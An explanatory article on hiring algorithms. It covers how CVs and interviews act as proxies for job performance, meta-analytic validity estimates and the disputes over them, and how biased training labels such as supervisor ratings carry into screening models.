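# Hiring algorithms and the proxy problem: predicting job performance from CVs and interviews

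## What does an employer want to know, and what does it see instead?

Hiring algorithms are computer programs that filter, score or rank job applicants. They use material the employer can collect before hiring, such as a CV, answers to a questionnaire or a recorded interview, to estimate how well each applicant would do the job. Testing candidates is much older than the software. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces it to examinations for the Chinese civil service thousands of years ago. Its modern form grew out of the industrial psychology of the early 1900s, and employers adopted it widely after the US government had tested soldiers in both world wars.

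Recruiters and hiring programs cannot observe work that an applicant has not done yet, so they have to use something else, a proxy, to predict it. Proxies predict performance only roughly, and many also carry information about an applicant's race, sex, age or disability.

### One vacancy, two applicants

Suppose a haulage firm needs a dispatch coordinator, the person who assigns drivers to loads and rearranges the schedule when a lorry breaks down. Two people apply. Ellis has nine years in dispatch at two firms and no degree. Morgan has four years in dispatch, a geography degree and a certificate in the scheduling software the firm uses, and has not had a job for the past two years.

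To choose well, the firm would need to know how many loads would leave on time under each candidate, how each would deal with an angry driver at five in the morning, and whether each would still be there in two years. The CVs list job titles, dates, a degree and a certificate. The firm may guess that nine years of experience are better than four, or that someone who has done the same job for nine years stopped improving after three, but the CVs don't show which guess is right.

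Four quantities describe the firm's position:

- Y is true productivity, the value of the work an applicant would do in this job.
- X is the set of observed features: everything about the applicant that the recruiter or the program takes in.
- S is the score computed from X. For a program it is a number. For a recruiter it may be no more than a place in the pile.
- L is the label, the recorded outcome that takes the place of Y when someone builds or corrects the scoring rule. A supervisor's rating, an employee's length of stay and a past hiring decision can all serve as labels.

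The developer of a hiring algorithm uses data on past employees or applicants to find a rule f that predicts L from X, then applies the rule to new applicants, so that S = f(X). This calculation never uses Y. The developer used L in place of Y when fitting the rule, and the firm uses X in place of Y when it chooses between Ellis and Morgan.

These substitutions cause different errors. Two applicants with identical CVs can differ widely in Y, and no rule that uses only CVs can tell them apart. The firm would have to observe something more, for instance by giving both a morning's trial at the dispatch desk. A bad label can bias the model's predictions. Suppose the firm's supervisors rate day-shift coordinators more kindly because they see them at work. A model fitted to those ratings will favour CVs that resemble the day shift's, and more data will only make it do so more consistently. Somebody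 has to choose the label, and most jobs have no obviously right one.

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, set up the problem in nearly the same way. Their employer sees an applicant's permissible traits, such as education and test scores, and sensitive traits, such as sex and race, but not the outcome it cares about, which they simplify to "qualified" or "not qualified". A decision succeeds if the employer hires a qualified applicant or rejects an unqualified one, and fails otherwise. In practice, an employer tends to find out only about the unqualified applicants it hired, because the qualified ones it rejected go to work for someone else. They also point out that none of these questions depends on the rule being software. A recruiter with twenty years' experience also has a rule, learned from watching which hires "worked out", usually in some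 manager's opinion. Both substitutions are therefore present in the recruiter's judgement too, but there is no record of them to inspect.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Writers on hiring use the word "proxy" in two senses, which causes a lot of confusion. A performance proxy is anything an employer observes and uses in place of job performance, such as years of experience, a test score or an interviewer's impression. A group proxy is a detail that carries information about race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait, whether or not it also predicts performance.

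Morgan's two-year gap can be both a performance proxy and a group proxy. It might suggest that Morgan's knowledge of routes and software is out of date, though that inference would be wrong if Morgan kept up with the trade while caring for a parent. The gap can also be a proxy for sex or disability, because the reasons people leave work include childbirth, caring and long illness, which do not affect men and women, or disabled and non-disabled people, equally.

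An invented example shows that the two questions are separate. Suppose 200 people apply for the dispatch job, 80 of them women, and 30 of the 200 have a gap of a year or more, 20 of them women. Women are then 40% of all applicants but 67% of those with a gap, so the gap is a group proxy in this pool. The firm can establish this from the application forms alone. To learn whether the gap predicts Y, it would have to compare the later work of people with and without gaps.

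Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* gives another example, the word "lacrosse" on a CV. Playing a team sport may have some real connection with working well in a team. But in the United States, lacrosse may also be played mostly by affluent white men, so a model that favours the word may select more of them. A developer can forbid the model to use "lacrosse" and hope it uses "sport" or "team" instead. That hope is reasonable, but the useful information may be lost along with the unwanted part.

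### From advertisement to offer

Hiring usually has four stages, though firms blur the boundaries. In sourcing, the employer advertises for applicants, and job sites rank vacancies for job seekers and candidates for recruiters. In screening, the employer narrows the pool to the people it wants to assess further. It then interviews them and gives them further tests. Finally, it decides whom to hire, often with a background check and sometimes with a tool that estimates how likely the candidate is to accept a given salary.

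*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides the process a little differently and adds a stage after the hire, evaluation. Appraisals, promotions and dismissals matter to hiring because they supply the labels for the next model. For example, an unfair dismissal shortens a person's recorded length of stay, which is one of the main outcomes that developers build screening models to predict.

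Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, says that only about three in 100 applications reach an interview (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). For nearly all the other applicants, the CV and application form provide most of the information the employer will ever have.

The simplest screening tool is a keyword filter. Someone at the haulage firm writes a rule, such as requiring a CV to contain "dispatch" and mention a driving licence. The program then passes or fails each applicant, so S has two values. An applicant who wrote "transport scheduling" instead of "dispatch" fails, and the reason is easy to find.

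CV-ranking models replace the handwritten rule with one fitted to data. As Brookings describes it, the developer supplies the CVs of current employees and a measure of their work, such as sales figures. The program finds words and phrases that the more successful employees tended to use, weights them, and scores new CVs accordingly. A phrase such as "increased revenue" may therefore raise a CV's score even though nobody decided that it should.

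In a game-based test, X is behaviour during play, such as reaction time or memory. The company Pymetrics, for example, turned applicants' play into scores for traits like "learning ability" and "decisiveness". This adds a step to the inference, because the play has to reveal the trait and the trait has to matter for the job. Fabris and colleagues note that some vendors instead measure how closely an applicant's play resembles that of desirable candidates, such as current employees. That avoids one doubtful step, but it treats the present workforce as the definition of a good one.

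In a scored video interview, applicants record answers to set questions, and software estimates their personality or general "hireability" from features such as facial expression, sentence length and tone of voice. This resembles a structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. But asking everyone the same questions isn't enough. The questions must also concern the job, and a score based partly on facial expression is hard to connect with how well someone would dispatch lorries.

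In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments. Eleven sold question-based tests, six analysed video and six used games, with some vendors offering more than one type. Employers can now also use language models, the general text-generating systems behind chatbots. A recruiter can give one a job description and a stack of CVs and ask for a shortlist, or have it ask applicants screening questions in conversation. It can score applicants without any outcome data from the employer. In that case, nobody has chosen a label for the job, and the scores depend on patterns in the text and feedback the developer used to train the model.

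### How many employers use these tools

*The State of AI in HR 2026* reports a US survey by SHRM, the professional body for human resources (HR) staff. In December 2025, 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. The respondents came from SHRM's research panel, the data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Many of the common uses in recruiting are clerical, such as extracting data from CVs, scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share of employers that let software score applicants is probably well under 27%.

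In November 2026, Human Resources Director reported a much higher figure from a Greenhouse poll, in which 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews. Greenhouse polled 1,347 people who recruit or manage hiring in five countries, including the United States, Germany and Australia. AI interviews are only one use of AI in recruiting, so the figure should be lower than SHRM's, but it is nearly double. The poll is more recent, which may explain some of the difference, but it also comes from a company that sells hiring software.

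Official statistics suggest lower adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Most firms are small, and many have no HR staff to answer SHRM's questions. Because the 18% covers every business function, the share of American firms that hire with AI is probably lower. The share of job seekers who encounter it is higher than the share of firms that use it, because the big employers that use it most also do much of the hiring. In the United Kingdom, CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) found that adoption of many recruitment technologies "remains fairly limited", though it is growing.

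Applicants use AI too. In CIPD's survey, 58% of employers reported more applications from unsuitable candidates, while 33% reported more from suitable ones, and 27% of those recruiting complained of "excessive" use of generative AI in applications. When anyone can produce a CV worded to fit the advertisement, employers can learn less from the wording than they used to. Employers who try to correct for this also make mistakes. In the Greenhouse poll, 34% of respondents said they often screened out legitimate candidates because an application looked fake or machine-written.

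### Validity and selection rates

Validity, written r, is the correlation between a selection measure and later job performance. It runs from −1 to 1. At zero, the score is no better than drawing lots, and at 1 it would put every applicant in the right order. If the relation is roughly a straight line, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will, on average, perform r standard deviations above average. With r = 0.3, if Ellis outscored Morgan by a full standard deviation, Ellis's expected advantage in performance would be less than a third of a standard deviation, and Morgan would quite often be the better hire.

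The employer cares about the correlation between S and Y. Researchers can compute only the correlation between S and some recorded outcome, so a high figure may mean that the score predicts supervisors' opinions well. A model can also be accurate overall and still fail for a particular group. Brookings gives the extreme example of a model that is 95% accurate because it is right about everyone in a group making up 95% of the population and wrong about everyone in the other 5%.

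American regulators use "validity" more broadly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, issued its Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures in 1978. Raghavan and colleagues explain that under the guidelines, an employer can validate a test by showing that it correlates with job outcomes (criterion validity), reproduces tasks from the job (content validity), or measures an underlying characteristic the job requires (construct validity).

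The remaining measures concern who gets through. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose the haulage firm's screening tool treats its 200 applicants like this:

| | Applied | Passed screening | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 30% |

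The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection step passes one group at a substantially lower rate. The rule alone does not decide whether the employer has broken the law. It may also be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring, a description that fits the Uniform Guidelines.

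The ratio is unstable in small pools. If the tool had passed 26 women instead of 24, the ratio would have been 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold. The ratio also contains no information about Y. A lottery has an impact ratio of 1 on average despite having zero validity, and a score with high validity can have a ratio far below 0.8.

The result also depends on which stages the measurement covers, because the ratios multiply. If women pass screening at 0.85 times the men's rate and then pass the interview at 0.85 times the men's rate, each stage clears the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio from application to offer is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below it.

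## How well do CVs and interviews predict job performance?

Choosing the applicant with the most years of experience is barely better than choosing at random, and using an unstructured interview is only somewhat better. Structured interviews predict job performance considerably better, but still leave most of its variation unexplained.

The evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was the standard summary for more than twenty years. It listed an average validity for each common way of choosing staff. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated those averages and lowered many of them by .10 to .20. The same team discussed the practical consequences in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of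 new findings* (2023).

| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | 80% range across workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Scored biographical data | .35 | .38 | .26 to .50 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Cognitive test | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
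| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

The ranges in the last column matter as much as the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but an employer who adopts one could plausibly get a validity anywhere from .18 to .66. Scored biographical data have a slightly lower average, but the low end of their range is higher, so Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer them. Validity varies partly because some assessments are carried out better than others. For example, ratings from assessment centres, where candidates act out simulated management tasks, are more valid when both psychologists and managers do the assessing. It also varies because studies count different things as "overall performance".

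### What the numbers mean for a hire

If scores and performance are jointly normally distributed with correlation r, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better performer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An employer with many applicants can do better by hiring only the highest scorers. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so hiring them should raise performance by 1.755 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between scores and performance.

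| Method | Validity | Higher scorer is the better performer | Average gain from hiring the top tenth | Share of those hires who are above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | .07 | 52% | 0.12 SD | 55% |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 56% | 0.33 SD | 63% |
| Cognitive test | .31 | 60% | 0.54 SD | 71% |
| Structured interview | .42 | 64% | 0.74 SD | 79% |

Suppose the haulage firm's 200 applicants would dispatch an average of 40 loads a day each on time, with a standard deviation of 5. If the firm used structured interviews to choose 20 of them, those hires would average about 3.7 more on-time loads a day than people hired at random. The gain would be about 1.7 loads if it used unstructured interviews, and 0.6 if it used years of experience.

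Experience is little help in choosing between Ellis, who has nine years of it, and Morgan, who has four, for a single vacancy. If five years is one standard deviation of experience in this pool, the probability that Ellis is the better dispatcher, judging by experience alone, is about 52%.

### How researchers arrive at a validity

Researchers commonly use two designs. In a predictive study, applicants take a test, the employer hires some of them, and the researcher later correlates the hires' scores with their performance ratings. In a concurrent study, the researcher tests current employees and correlates their scores with their ratings. Concurrent studies are quicker because researchers don't have to wait for new hires to settle in. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent.

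Either way, the raw correlation is usually too low, and researchers make two corrections.

The first correction deals with unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employees often disagree, and Sackett and colleagues put the typical correlation between them at .60, which is the reliability of one supervisor's rating. Random disagreement weakens the correlation between ratings and anything else, so the researcher divides the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability. If a reasoning test correlates at .24 with dispatchers' ratings, the corrected correlation is .24 / √.60, or .31. This estimates how well the test would predict a rating free of random error, but it doesn't correct for a prejudice that all the supervisors share.

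The choice of reliability affects the estimate. Supervisors agree less about managers, with a reliability of .46, and using that value raised the estimate for assessment centres from .29 to .33. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, propose a much larger correction. Their critics, in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, describe it as squaring the raw correlation and multiplying by four, because only about a quarter of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the people rated. This is equivalent to assuming a reliability of .25, and it would raise the dispatchers' correlation from .24 to .48, although the test would still select the same people.

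The second correction deals with range restriction. If the firm hired only people who did well on the reasoning test, its staff will all have fairly high scores, and differences among them will predict little. The test may still have been very useful for telling the original applicants apart. To correct for this, the researcher needs u, the standard deviation of scores among staff divided by the standard deviation among applicants. The simplest formula is

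corrected r = (r / u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1)).

With r = .31 and u = .67, the result is .44. Researchers correct for reliability first, because the reliability estimate comes from people the firm has already hired.

### Why the older figures were too high

The formula is sound, but the source of u was a problem. Only studies with applicants record how widely applicants' scores vary, and in many of those studies the employer had used the test to hire, which greatly narrows the range of scores among those hired. Meta-analysts applied the average u from such studies to all the others, including the concurrent ones.

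In a concurrent study the employer usually chose its staff by some other means, perhaps a CV and a chat. That narrows the staff's test scores only so far as the CV and the chat go along with the test. Suppose the firm took the best tenth of applicants on its own overall impression:

- If the impression and the test were the same thing, u would be .41.
- If they correlated at .70, u would be .77.
- If they correlated at .50, u would be .89.
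- If they correlated at .30, u would be .96.

Sackett and colleagues say that different selection methods seldom correlate above .50, so range restriction should be slight in most concurrent studies, even when the employer was selective. Correcting with an average u of .67 would therefore adjust for a narrowing of scores that mostly did not happen. When they have no credible estimate of u, they leave the result uncorrected and accept that it will be somewhat low. Practitioners told them they were relieved to see the new figures because they had never been able to reproduce the old ones in their own companies.

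### Objections and replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions in which range restriction matters in concurrent studies. It can be large, for instance, when an employer hired very selectively using a measure similar to the test being studied. The reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, accepts this but treats such settings as too uncommon to make up most of the evidence.

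*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le) adds that the same correction policy cannot suit every selection method. Average u is around .90 for personality measures but around .70 for cognitive tests, so leaving both uncorrected understates the validity of cognitive tests more. The paper proposes estimating applicants' spread from national norms, reduced by about 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. It argues that an imperfect estimate is better than assuming no restriction.

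They also quoted part of a sentence from a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues as evidence that predictive and concurrent studies give roughly equal correlations. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett's team pointed to the rest of that sentence. For cognitive tests, the review found an average correlation of .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and .26 in predictive studies where the employer hired on them. One would expect this pattern if hiring on a test narrows the range of scores, but a gap of .08 between studies of different workplaces doesn't prove it.

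The most heated argument is about cognitive tests. Much of the older evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used for decades. The psychologist John Hunter had no applicant data for it, so in 1983 he pooled workers from many occupations and used the spread of their scores as the applicants' spread, which gave u = .67. *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) defends his figure. It says that the battery's manual reports the standard deviations, that these show a real narrowing of the spread, and that Sackett's team set the data aside in favour of a hypothesis.

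Sackett and colleagues replied that a later analysis of the technical reports behind Hunter's data gives u = .77, or .86 after the 10% reduction. In newer studies using the same test battery, covering about 38,000 people, the estimated spread of scores was only 6% larger among applicants than among staff.

Both sides have overstated their case a little. Using Sackett's own preferred value of u = .86 in the simple formula raises the cognitive-test estimate from .31 to about .35, which implies that the headline figure is slightly low. Formulas for indirect range restriction, where the employer selected on something other than the test, can give larger corrections. But u = .67 looks hard to defend for staff who were mostly hired some other way.

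Newer studies give even lower estimates. Sackett's 2023 update reported an average validity of .23 for cognitive tests in studies from this century. The published version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, reported .22, from 153 samples with 40,740 people. The team tentatively attributes the lower figure to there being fewer manufacturing jobs and more jobs that depend on teamwork. Ones and Viswesvaran find this implausible in an economy that demands more learning, and suspected that the newer studies came disproportionately from researchers promoting rival tests. Sackett and colleagues then compared studies with and without that aim and found no difference in validity. The newer analysis still does not correct its concurrent studies for range restriction, so the original disagreement applies to it too.

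The dispute over the new ranking continues. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the ranking "flawed and misleading" because a gap between two methods may reflect differences in range restriction rather than in how well they predict performance. Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh, Ones, Viswesvaran and colleagues published another defence of cognitive testing in September 2025.

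Bobko's objection is a good reason not to make much of the difference between .42 and .40, or even between .42 and .31. It matters less for the two weakest methods in the table, which would still be poor guides after Hunter's large correction. Unstructured interviews would rise from .19 to .28 and years of experience from .07 to .10.

### Why free-form interviews mislead

Many interviewers would find the .19 figure hard to believe because talking with an applicant feels so informative. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested why it feels that way.

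In one study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's previous GPA and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them also predicted the GPA of a second student, whom they never met, from background information alone.

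Some interviewers could ask anything. Others could ask only questions with two possible answers, and in about half of those interviews the interviewee secretly switched to random answers midway. To choose each random answer, the interviewee looked at the first letters of the question's last two words, and said yes if both were in the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise.

The interviews made the predictions worse. Predictions made after an interview correlated with actual GPA at .31, compared with .61 for predictions made without one and .65 for copying the previous GPA. Interviewers who had received random answers predicted GPA no worse than the rest and were just as likely to say they had learned something valuable. Their average agreement with that statement was 3.31 on a four-point scale, against 3.00 and 3.12 in the other two groups, a difference well within chance.

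Dana and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is dilution, in which irrelevant impressions crowd out the useful facts. The second is what they call sensemaking, in which an interviewer can fit almost any answer into a coherent story. They describe a woman who had the wrong time for a job interview and arrived 25 minutes late, believing she was early. Nobody asked her about it, and the panel offered her the job. One member was impressed by how composed she had stayed despite being so late, though the same calm could have struck the panel as arrogance.

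In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. They were then told that half the recordings contained random answers, and had to guess which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine. This time, interviews did not reduce accuracy. Predictions correlated with GPA at .28 with an interview and .26 without one, while previous GPA alone correlated at only .37. In a third experiment, 169 students read a description of the set-up and ranked the types of interview by how much they would help. Of these students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview at all.

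The evidence that interviews do harm is thus weaker than the evidence that they create false confidence. In the first experiment, there were only seven GPAs to predict, the interviewers were amateurs, and the previous GPA was an unusually good alternative to the interview. An employer with only a CV has less valuable information to dilute, and may gain a little from a conversation. But at the University of Texas Medical School at Houston, the interviewers were professionals. In 1979 a new law forced the school to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had already rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of their training and a year of practice, they had done as well as the students the school had initially chosen.

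### Why structure helps

A structured interview gives interviewers less freedom to fit an applicant's answers into a coherent story. They cannot drop a line of questioning that threatens a good first impression. Because every applicant answers the same questions, interviewers can compare a likeable person's weak answer with a less likeable person's strong one. Scoring each answer on a fixed scale also commits them to a judgment before they settle on an overall story.

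McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 correlations from 86,311 people and found that an interview's validity depended on its content as well as its structure. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that structured interviews predict performance well largely because their designers start from an analysis of the job, so the questions measure the same skills as the performance ratings. For the dispatch job, an interviewer might ask both candidates to describe a day when two drivers called in sick, and score what they did about the loads.

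Hough and Oswald note that likeable people can get higher ratings from both interviewers and supervisors. Because supervisor ratings are the label, some of the .42 correlation may also reflect likeability rather than better work.

Structured interviews take staff time, so they are hard to use on hundreds of applicants, and employers usually combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the best weighting of six common methods, including a structured interview, biographical data and a cognitive test, would reach a validity of .61. Dropping the cognitive test would lower this only to .56, compared with a fall from .66 to .46 under the older estimates. Employers who worry about the large gap between Black and white applicants' average scores on cognitive tests would therefore lose less validity by leaving the tests out than the older estimates suggested.

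### CV entries taken one by one

Most applicants never reach an interview, so the screening decision rests on the CV. The CV entries that are easiest to count, years of experience and years of education, are poor predictors of job performance. The correlation for experience, as noted earlier, is .07, with a range that includes zero. For education, Schmidt and Hunter reported .10, which Sackett's team did not re-estimate.

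These figures describe differences among people who had already applied for a job or were doing it, so they don't imply that an untrained surgeon is as good as a trained one. When a job requires a degree and two years' experience, further differences in education and experience among applicants do little to predict who will perform better. Job knowledge tests, which measure what people are supposed to learn from experience, have a correlation of .40 with job performance. The haulage firm would learn more by asking Ellis and Morgan how they would reroute six lorries around a closed motorway than by comparing their years of experience.

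The new ranking of 25 methods has no validity figures for many other CV entries, such as employment gaps, certificates and names of previous employers. Recruiters who reject Morgan for a two-year gap are using it as a proxy for job performance, but the ranking doesn't show how well such a gap predicts performance.

Facts about a person's past can predict job performance well when they are scored in combination, a method known as biodata. An employer asks every applicant the same questions about such things as previous jobs, training and achievements. The average validity is .38 when researchers weight each answer by its observed relation to performance, and .22 when they set the weights by judgment. However, Hough and Oswald cite evidence that this difference largely disappears if the questions and the performance measure concern the same thing.

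Weak predictors can be more useful in combination because each adds a little separate information. Fifteen uncorrelated items, each with a validity of .10, would together reach √15 × .10, or about .39, if the employer knew the right weights. CV-ranking models also combine weak predictors, but applicants choose what to put on a CV, whereas a biodata form asks everyone the same questions. An entry missing from a CV may mean only that the applicant left it out. The .38 for biodata forms is therefore no evidence that a program reading CVs will do as well.

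Real items also overlap, so the employer needs more than fifteen and has to estimate their weights from its own records. A firm with 40 dispatchers cannot do this, because in a sample that small, an item unrelated to performance will typically show a correlation of about .16, positive or negative, which is larger than the real effects the firm is looking for.

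## What is a hiring algorithm trained to predict?

Even a firm with 40,000 dispatchers, and so enough records to estimate the weights, would have to decide which recorded outcome its program should predict. The usual choices are supervisors' ratings, sales or other output, promotion, length of stay, past hiring decisions and resemblance to current staff. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) calls this the criterion problem. Researchers can check a test against job performance, but they generally have no higher standard for checking the measure of performance itself.

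Some vendors don't use the employer's data. Of the 18 vendors whose websites Raghavan and colleagues read in 2019, eight built models from the employer's data, seven adapted their assessments to the employer without using its data, and three gave no details. Without that data, an assessment relies on someone's opinion of what the job needs instead of a recorded label.

### How an error in the label reaches the model

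Suppose the label is

L = Y + b(G) + ε,

where Y is true productivity, G is the employee's group, b(G) is the average amount by which the label overstates or understates that group's productivity, and ε is random error that averages zero. A model that fits the label perfectly predicts the average label among people with features X in group G:

E[L | X, G] = E[Y | X, G] + b(G).

The random error has gone, because high and low errors cancel out over enough employees. The group error remains in full.

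Deleting the group from the data removes only part of the problem. The model then adds the average of b(G) among people with the same features. If b is −5 for women and zero for men, and 80% of the people with a certain CV entry are women, the model lowers the prediction by 4 for everyone with that entry, including the men.

Suppose supervisors rate six dispatchers and put every woman five loads a day below her real output. This bias is larger than one would expect in practice, which makes its effect easy to see.

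| Dispatcher | True output (loads a day) | Supervisor's rating (in loads) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 46 | 46 |
| Beth | 45 | 40 |
| Carl | 42 | 42 |
| Dora | 41 | 36 |
| Eric | 38 | 38 |
| Faye | 37 | 32 |

A program reproduces these ratings exactly, and the firm uses it to fill two vacancies from six applicants just like these. The program picks Adam and Carl, who average 44 loads, while Adam and Beth would have averaged 45.5.

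A developer cannot detect the mistake by validating the program against the same ratings. The program's scores correlate with the ratings at 1.00, although they correlate with true output at only .83. A program that predicted true output perfectly would correlate with the ratings at .83, so a developer comparing the two programs on the ratings would discard the better one.

The standard check for group bias, a differential-prediction study, fails in the same way. It tests whether the same score predicts the same job performance in each group, and another National Academies volume applied it to the General Aptitude Test Battery. If these ratings are the measure of performance, the biased program passes the check, and the perfect program fails because it appears to overestimate every woman by five loads.

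If the supervisors' errors were unrelated to sex, the developer would need data on more employees to find the right weights, but the errors would not push women down the ranking as a group.

### Supervisors' ratings

A rating can cover parts of the job that are not counted, such as how a dispatcher calms an angry driver. Sackett and colleagues used .60 for agreement between two supervisors, but other estimates of the reliability of ratings differ. An older review, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found .65, with .57 for managers and .68 for other staff. At .65, about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings is not shared with a second supervisor's. Agreement cannot be used to estimate b, because supervisors can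 share a prejudice.

Ratings from different years are not independent either. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025) found in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* that managers at one company generally rated white women above men, and people of colour below white employees. The gaps stayed the same in a year when managers did not see employees' self-evaluations before rating them, because the managers anchored on ratings from previous years. A developer who averages several years of ratings may therefore be counting one early opinion several times.

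Each observed gap between two groups is the true gap in productivity plus the difference in b. The company had no objective records to separate the two, so the observed gaps are not estimates of b. In Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), the researchers say they told the company they could not prove bias, but that the pattern should give it pause.

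Where objective records exist, such as counts of units produced, researchers can compare the gap in ratings with the gap in output. They measure each gap as a standardised difference, d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) pooled 572 comparisons covering about 110,000 American workers. White employees averaged 0.28 higher than Black employees on ratings and 0.22 higher on objective measures. Random error spreads scores out and so shrinks d, especially for ratings. Corrected for this error, the gaps were 0.40 and 0.27, and the difference of 0.13 would be a rough estimate of the bias in ratings.

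Other reviews disagree on whether the racial gap is larger in ratings or in objective measures. *Fairness in Personnel Selection* found a gap between white and non-white employees of .284 on ratings and almost none on objective results, so nearly the whole gap in ratings could be bias. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found Black–white gaps on objective measures that were as large as those in ratings, or somewhat larger. Much depends on which measures a review includes. McKay and McDaniel found a gap of 0.53 on job knowledge tests and 0.09 on attendance, and Black employees did very slightly better on accidents. When Roth and colleagues compared objective counts and ratings of the same thing, quantity of work, they found gaps of 0.32 on the counts and 0.09 on the ratings, but the objective figure came from only 774 people. The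 average bias against Black employees is probably small, though nobody has measured it well.

An average can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. In *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, Kraiger and Ford (1985) found that white raters rated white employees higher and Black raters rated Black employees higher, though they had 74 studies of white raters and only 14 of Black raters. In workplaces, the effect was more likely where there were few Black employees. The amount of random error may also differ by group. In *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* (1990), Kraiger and Ford found that ratings were more closely related to measured performance for Black employees than for white ones.

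A weak model can turn a bias of 0.13 into a large difference in hiring rates. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally productive, but the label understates one group's productivity by 0.13 standard deviations. If the applicants' features have a validity of .40, the model's predictions have a standard deviation only .40 times that of productivity. A model that can distinguish the groups therefore lowers the understated group's scores by 0.13 / 0.40, or about a third of a standard deviation of the scores. An employer that hires the top tenth of applicants will then hire 7.2% of that group and 12.8% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.56.

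### Sales and other output

Counting sales or on-time loads avoids relying on the supervisor's opinion, and in some jobs the count is close to what the employer is paying for. But the count leaves out work that benefits others, such as training a new colleague. It also reflects an employee's opportunities as well as ability, so a dispatcher with the worst routes will have fewer loads on time. McKay and McDaniel deliberately kept studies in which Black and white police officers patrolled districts with different crime rates, so some of the racial gap they found in objective measures may reflect the assignments.

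A biased supervisor can also change a worker's actual output. In *Study finds that working under biased managers can impact workplace performance* (2017), the researcher Pallais explains that biased managers in grocery stores seemed to interact less with minority workers, and that clerks put in more effort when they know someone is watching. Even an accurate count of a clerk's work may therefore be a biased label for hiring, because it understates what the same clerk would do under a different manager.

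### Promotion, pay and length of stay

Promotion is useful as a label because it reflects the firm's judgement of an employee over several years, but it also depends on whether a post falls vacant and on what the employee had a chance to do. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that who got to lead project teams was crucial to explaining why women won fewer promotions early in their careers.

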